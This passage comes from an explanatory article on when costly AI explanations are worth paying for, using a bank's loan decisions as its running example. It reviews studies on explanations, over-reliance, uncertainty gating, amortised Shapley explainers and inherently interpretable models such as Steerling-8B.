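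One of their tests does favour a longer explanation. The task was to tell whether a model had seen toxic comments in training, based on its one to five most important sparse autoencoder features. An ideal user gained nothing after the third feature, but users simulated by a language model, Qwen3-14B, kept improving, with a gain of 0.02 from three features and 0.04 from five. People might not benefit from the extra features, because they get tired and bored and the language model doesn't.

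### Average effects across many studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies in which people chose between predefined answers. The results are standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by how much individual scores vary.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
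|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanation, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, advice with an explanation adds about five correct decisions in 100, and the explanation accounts for about one of them. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect of the explanation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found a small, nonsignificant effect.

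The type of explanation made no significant difference. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Haag didn't compare short explanations with long ones or cheap explainers with expensive ones, so some of them may help more. But given the average effect, the methods researchers usually test are unlikely to have a large benefit. The analysis also excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, so it may miss cases where people learn something for later decisions.

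Results from one dataset in *Beyond AI advice* suggest that explanations don't improve even experts' decisions. Dermatologists were no more accurate with explained AI advice than with plain AI advice. A method that combines independent judgements from people and AI, without explanations, raised their accuracy by three percentage points. This method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. Some of the exceptions involved fake hotel reviews, where the human judgements added little.

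In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suggest that many experiments never gave people a chance to learn from explanations. Most of the 74 studies they re-analysed, which Vaccaro and colleagues had collected, used about 30 trials and never told participants whether they had been right. The re-analysis uses a stricter measure than Haag's, because it compares people working with AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever does better.

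In studies with explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31 (from −0.48 to −0.11). In studies with both explanations and feedback, the effect was 0.30, but it could plausibly lie between −0.18 and 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that people can use explanations once they have seen which kinds tend to accompany wrong answers.

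However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The −0.31 doesn't mean that explanations caused the harm, since people often do worse than a strong AI even without explanations.

Feedback would be hard to provide at the bank. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and she never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

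### When checking takes less effort than doing the task

The best evidence that explanations can improve decisions concerns over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats over-reliance as partly a choice about effort. People can accept the AI's answer, use the explanation to check it, or do the task alone, and they tend to choose whichever seems to give the most benefit for the effort.

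As a simplified example, suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and a loan officer considers a mistake as bad as 15 minutes of extra work. Accepting the AI's answer is then as bad, on average, as 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes of extra work. Assume that the officer makes no mistakes when checking the answer with the explanation or doing the task alone. The table compares the options in minutes of work.

| Situation | Accept | Check | Do it alone | Best choice |
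|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard case, clear explanation | 3 | 2 | 10 | Check |
| Hard case, confusing explanation | 3 | 5 | 10 | Accept |
| Easy case, clear explanation | 3 | 2 | 1 | Do it alone |
| Hard case, confusing explanation, mistakes matter twice as much | 6 | 5 | 10 | Check |

Without an explanation, the officer would accept the AI's answer in a hard case and repeat its mistakes. A clear explanation prevents this by making the answer worth the effort of checking. In the easy case, she would do the task herself anyway, so the explanation changes nothing. Researchers who tested only easy cases would therefore conclude that explanations don't reduce over-reliance. The confusing explanation doesn't help in the hard case, even if it is perfectly accurate, because reading it takes more effort than the officer thinks avoiding a mistake is worth.

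The experiments by Vasconcelos et al. matched these predictions. On harder tasks, people given explanations used them, and they relied on the AI's wrong answers less than people who saw only its predictions. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when participants could earn a bonus for doing the task properly. The experiments also measured how much money people would give up to avoid effort. Participants accepted less money in exchange for an AI's help on a harder task, or for an AI with explanations that were easier to understand.

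This supports clear explanations more than detailed ones. Extra detail helps if it makes the AI's answer quicker to check, for example by pointing to the sentence in a contract that settles a question. It does harm if it makes checking slower without making it more reliable. Attributions often give people no way to check the answer. A chart may show that a short credit history and many inquiries led a model to predict default, but a loan officer still can't tell from it whether the applicant would repay.

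Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only if they allow people to verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues reply that less direct information can be more useful if it leads people to make better use of what they know themselves. For example, a warning that the model is unreliable doesn't reveal the right answer, but it can help an officer decide when to trust her own judgement.

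*Knowing (Not) to Know* provides some support for this view. In two experiments, domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. They read the explanation only once, at the start, so the effort was spread over all their later decisions.

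## When is a cheap explanation enough?

A cheap explanation is enough unless a more expensive one would change people's actions often enough, and usefully enough, to cover its extra cost. The expensive explanation is worth buying when

$$p \times V > C$$

where p is the chance that it changes an action, V is the average value of the change, and C is the extra cost, including the reader's time. Decision theorists use the same reasoning to decide whether any piece of information is worth paying for. If the new explanation corrects an attribution but everyone acts as before, p is zero and the correction is worth nothing. V can even be negative if the longer or more detailed version misleads people.

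### Three cases

The table applies the rule to the bank. The chances and values are assumptions, so a bank should substitute its own.

| Case | Extra cost | Chance of a changed action | Value of the change | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk screening, per applicant | $0.055 | 0.02% | $100 | $0.02 |
| One contested denial | $120 | 5% | $5,000 | $250 |
| One-time model audit | $20,000 | 2% | $3 million | $60,000 |

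In the bulk case, the bank explains a million decisions by permutation sampling and considers using 10,000 random orders per decision instead of 100. At a millisecond per model call and $1 per machine hour, the extra orders cost 5.5 cents per applicant, or $55,000 in total. Suppose they change one of the four stated reasons for 1% of applicants, and 2% of those people act differently as a result, for example by correcting an error in their file. If each of those 200 people gains $100, the total benefit is $20,000, so the bank should keep using 100 orders.

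It could do better by using the extra orders only for applicants whose fourth and fifth features have nearly equal scores. If 5% of applicants have scores this close, the additional computing costs $2,750 and provides most of the benefit. That benefit may still be overstated, because naming the slightly weaker of two nearly equal reasons does little harm.

In the contested case, an applicant appeals, and an analyst can spend two more hours on the file at $60 an hour. That work is worth its $120 cost if it has more than a 2.4% chance of changing the outcome. Computing exact Shapley values for the applicant takes 17 minutes of machine time and costs only about 29 cents, but the analyst would probably learn more from trying other reference groups, which can change the main reason for a denial, and from checking the underlying records.

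The answer also depends on whose benefit counts. If $4,000 of the $5,000 goes to the applicant, the bank's own expected benefit is only $50, and a bank that ignored the applicant's share would not do the work. This is one argument for requiring such reviews by law.

In the audit, the bank pays for deeper tests before it releases a new model, such as retraining without a suspicious batch of records. In the table, the assumed chance that these tests find a fault a cheap audit would miss is 2%, and the assumed cost of that fault is $3 per decision, or $3 million over a million decisions. Methods that would be far too expensive to use on each prediction can therefore be worth buying for an audit, because the bank pays once and the correction affects every later decision. But if managers will release the model whatever the auditors find, the audit can't change the decision, so p is zero and even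 a cheap audit wastes money.

### Skipping the predictions a model is unsure about

The near-tie check is one way to direct computing to particular cases. Mikriukov and colleagues propose a more general signal, epistemic uncertainty, which is a model's uncertainty due to limited training data. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, they measure it by how much the trees' predictions differ. The uncertainty is low if the trees' estimates of an applicant's chance of default range from 28% to 31%, and high if they range from 5% to 70%. For a neural network, they run the same input 50 times, randomly switching off different units each time, and measure the spread of the predictions.

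Uncertainty gating computes this figure before any explanation and skips the most uncertain inputs. Compared with explaining everything, the total cost is

$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu)$$

where m is the number of model calls needed to measure uncertainty, d is the number needed for an explanation, and ν is the share of inputs skipped. For a neural network explained with LIME, m is 50 and d is 5,000, so skipping half the inputs gives a cost of 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. A random forest produces the uncertainty estimate as part of its prediction, so skipping half the inputs cuts the cost almost exactly in half.

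The formula also implies that gating saves passes only if ν is larger than m/d. SmoothGrad with 20 copies takes 40 passes, fewer than the 50 needed to measure the uncertainty, so gating would increase the number of passes no matter how many inputs the user skipped. Integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 100 passes, so gating would save passes only if the user skipped more than half the inputs.

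Mikriukov and colleagues tested gating by adding random noise at ten strengths to 500 inputs from each dataset. They measured stability by how little the noise changed the ranking of features, with 1 meaning no change. The table shows the average stability of the explanations that remained after gating.

| Data and explainer | Explain all | Skip 50% | Skip 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans, TreeSHAP | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
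| Rice, TreeSHAP | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.976 |
| Wine, TreeSHAP | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.797 |
| Beans, LIME | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| Rice, LIME | 0.751 | 0.811 | 0.828 |
| Wine, LIME | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.722 |

On the bean data, skipping half the inputs based on the model's uncertainty halved the computation for TreeSHAP and raised average stability from 0.821 to 0.937. The average rose because unstable explanations dropped out, not because any individual explanation became more stable. On the wine data with LIME, average stability fell slightly, so uncertainty did not pick out the unstable explanations. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the subjective quality ratings in the wine data leave the model similarly uncertain about most wines. It therefore makes sense to check that uncertainty differs a lot between inputs before using it to decide which ones to skip.

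Gating also discards good explanations. When it skipped half the bean inputs, 99.6% of the remaining TreeSHAP explanations passed the researchers' stability threshold, but 39% of all the explanations that would have passed were for skipped inputs.

The evidence on fidelity is weaker than the evidence on stability. Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the model's log-odds moved. The log-odds moved much further for inputs with low uncertainty, which they interpret as a sign of more faithful explanations. But confident predictions usually start further from the middle of the scale, so their log-odds could move further even if all the explanations were equally faithful. Mikriukov and colleagues also added meaningless features to the data, and SHAP assigned those features more importance when uncertainty was high. That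 may be correct if the model relied on the meaningless features for those inputs.

A bigger practical problem is that the skipped cases may be the ones that most need explaining. An applicant unlike past borrowers has good reason to question the model's decision, and a US lender must give reasons for a denial even if the model's prediction was uncertain. Gating is easier to defend when nobody is entitled to an explanation of each case, such as when a researcher wants a sample of stable explanations to study.

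Mikriukov and colleagues also propose sending uncertain cases to a more expensive explainer instead of skipping them. They infer that this would help because uncertainty and stability are linked, but they did not test it. It should help when the instability comes from estimation error. TreeSHAP has no estimation error, so its unstable rankings must come from changes in the model's output or from features with nearly equal scores. Using more compute to estimate the same Shapley values would not make those rankings more stable.

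### Correcting only the poor explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested a form of routing that looks for errors in the explanation instead of uncertainty in the model. It starts with an amortised explainer, like those trained by FastSHAP or stochastic amortisation, and adds sampling only where the network's explanation is likely to be poor. It works as follows:

1. Train a second small network to predict how far each amortised explanation will be from a sampled one.
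2. Choose what share of inputs can keep the amortised explanation, and set the error threshold accordingly.
3. For each remaining input, run a sampling explainer and combine the two results.

The combined explanation is

$$\phi = \lambda\,\phi_{\text{amortised}} + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

The researchers choose λ, the weight on the amortised scores, separately for groups of inputs with similar predicted errors. If the mean squared error is 0.04 for the amortised scores and 0.02 for the sampled scores, and the errors are unrelated, the best λ is one-third. The combined error is about 0.013, lower than that of either method.

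The user can set the average cost in advance. If sampling takes n model calls and a share α of inputs keeps the amortised explanation, the average number of calls is

$$1 + (1-\alpha)\,n$$

where the 1 is the pass through the amortised explainer. For the bank's 20 features, 12 random orders take 241 calls. Correcting the worst fifth of explanations would take about 49 calls per applicant on average.

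Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets and two text classifiers. The table shows how far the amortised explanations were from high-quality Shapley values, for all inputs and for the half with the lowest predicted errors.

| Dataset | Mean squared error, all inputs | Mean squared error, best half |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News popularity | 0.032 | 0.025 |
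| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The predicted errors were very informative for census income and toxic text, but much less so for news popularity. On two of the datasets, the sampled explanations were worse than the amortised ones, so replacing the amortised explanations with sampled ones increased the error, but combining the two still reduced it. On toxic text, the method had a lower error with about 1,000 model calls than plain sampling had with about 6,000.

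A corrected explanation can still be poor. On the Yelp reviews, correcting 20% of the explanations raised their rank correlation with the high-quality ones from 0.2 to just over 0.3. The network that predicts errors also learns from past inputs, so it may fail on the same unusual applicants as the amortised explainer. The bank could use the completeness gap as a second warning sign. The method's inventors produced all of the published results, all of which concern Shapley values.

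Reusing stored explanations for similar inputs is another option. Singh and Roy (2026) report in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* that this helped cut waiting times by 38%, with a fidelity of 0.923 compared with 0.945 for new explanations computed in the cloud.

### Using a model that explains itself

A bank doesn't need a separate explainer if its model is simple enough to read. For example, a scorecard might add 40 points for a short credit history and 25 for many recent inquiries, and the bank might decline anyone who scores above 60. The same calculation explains the decision, so each further explanation costs the bank almost nothing.

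The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that imitates a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. She also disputed that complex models are always more accurate, finding that simpler ones often predict about as well on structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records.

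Her first argument works best against surrogate models. An exact Shapley value doesn't imitate the whole model, so it can be a correct answer to a narrower question. Her second argument applies less to photographs and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. A "simple" model can also be hard to read. For example, few loan officers could follow a scorecard with 200 terms.

Even a small loss of accuracy can cost more than the explanations. Suppose the scorecard makes one more mistake per 1,000 decisions than a tree ensemble, and each mistake costs $1,000. The extra mistakes then cost an average of $1 per decision, about 18 times the price of the 10,000-order explanations in the bulk case. If the scorecard is equally accurate, it is the better choice. The bank can check this by training both models and comparing their accuracy on applicants left out of the training data.

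The forecaster built by Zheng and colleagues showed that a neural network can also provide its own explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters called Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs. They first used an automated system to label over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections". During training, they forced the model to express its last internal state as a sum of concept directions before choosing a word. The score for a possible word y is therefore

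$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot (\hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon)$$

Here k̂ is the part of the state that comes from labelled concepts, û is the part from concepts the model learned without labels, ε is the remainder, and W_y converts the state into a score for y. A word's score of 4.0 might consist of 2.0 from labelled concepts, 1.5 from unlabelled ones and 0.5 from the remainder. The model already computes these parts, so listing them takes almost no extra computing. But attributing an output to words in the prompt still requires integrated gradients, and only a similarity search links the model to its training data.

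The decomposition is exact, but it covers only the last step, so it doesn't explain why the model activated a concept. The labels may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues warn, for example, that a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. They report that concepts account for 89% of the size of the contributions in the version trained to follow instructions, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts, so people can't necessarily understand 89% of each prediction.

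Steerling-8B is less capable than most of the open models of similar size in the comparison. The table shows average benchmark scores, which for the other models are unweighted means of the figures that Madsen and colleagues list.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Other models, range | Other models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6 | 48.2 to 67.3 | 57.8 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 33.6 | 27.9 to 55.4 | 45.4 |

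The base model scored about 11% below the average of the other models, and the instruction-trained version about 26% below. Madsen and colleagues point out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the concepts. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the gap to the best current models of this size is probably larger.

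To measure how much the concepts alone reduce performance, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, one with the concepts and one without. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger. This is better evidence than the comparison with other companies' models, but they acknowledge that it is biased. The concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters of the smallest models and 4% of Steerling-8B's. This handicaps the smallest models most, so performance appears to improve faster with scale than it really does. There seems to be no independent test of either claim.

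A model with built-in explanations saves money on later explanations, but somebody has to label the data and train it first. It also can't explain a model that a company already uses. A bank whose chatbot runs on another company's model must usually choose between keeping that model with outside explainers and switching to a possibly weaker one with built-in explanations.

### A practical order of work

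Google DeepMind's researchers recommend trying simple methods first when studying a model's internals, and the same order makes sense for other explanations:

1. Decide what action the explanation could change, and choose a cheap method that measures the right quantity.
2. Run the cheap method and a more expensive one on a sample of cases, including some unusual or borderline ones.
3. Compare the results in the form that people will use, such as the four reasons in a denial notice.
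4. Upgrade only if the differences would change enough actions to cover the extra cost.

In the bulk case, a changed notice is worth $2 on average, because 2% of the people affected gain $100. At an extra cost of 5.5 cents per applicant, upgrading everyone is worthwhile only if it changes more than 2.75% of notices. The bank can test this on 200 randomly chosen applicants, plus the unusual ones, which it should count separately. Running 10,000 orders for each of the 200 takes about 11 hours of machine time and costs $11. If none of the 200 notices changes, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5% and keep the cheap method. If 20 change, upgrading is probably worthwhile, though the bank should first check whether the changes occur only in an identifiable group, such as applicants with near ties.

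Two explainers can agree and both be wrong, so the bank should also edit a feature that the explanation ranks highly in a few cases and rerun the model, which takes one model call per edit. It should repeat the whole comparison when it replaces the model or its applicants change, because a method that was good enough before may not be good enough after either change.
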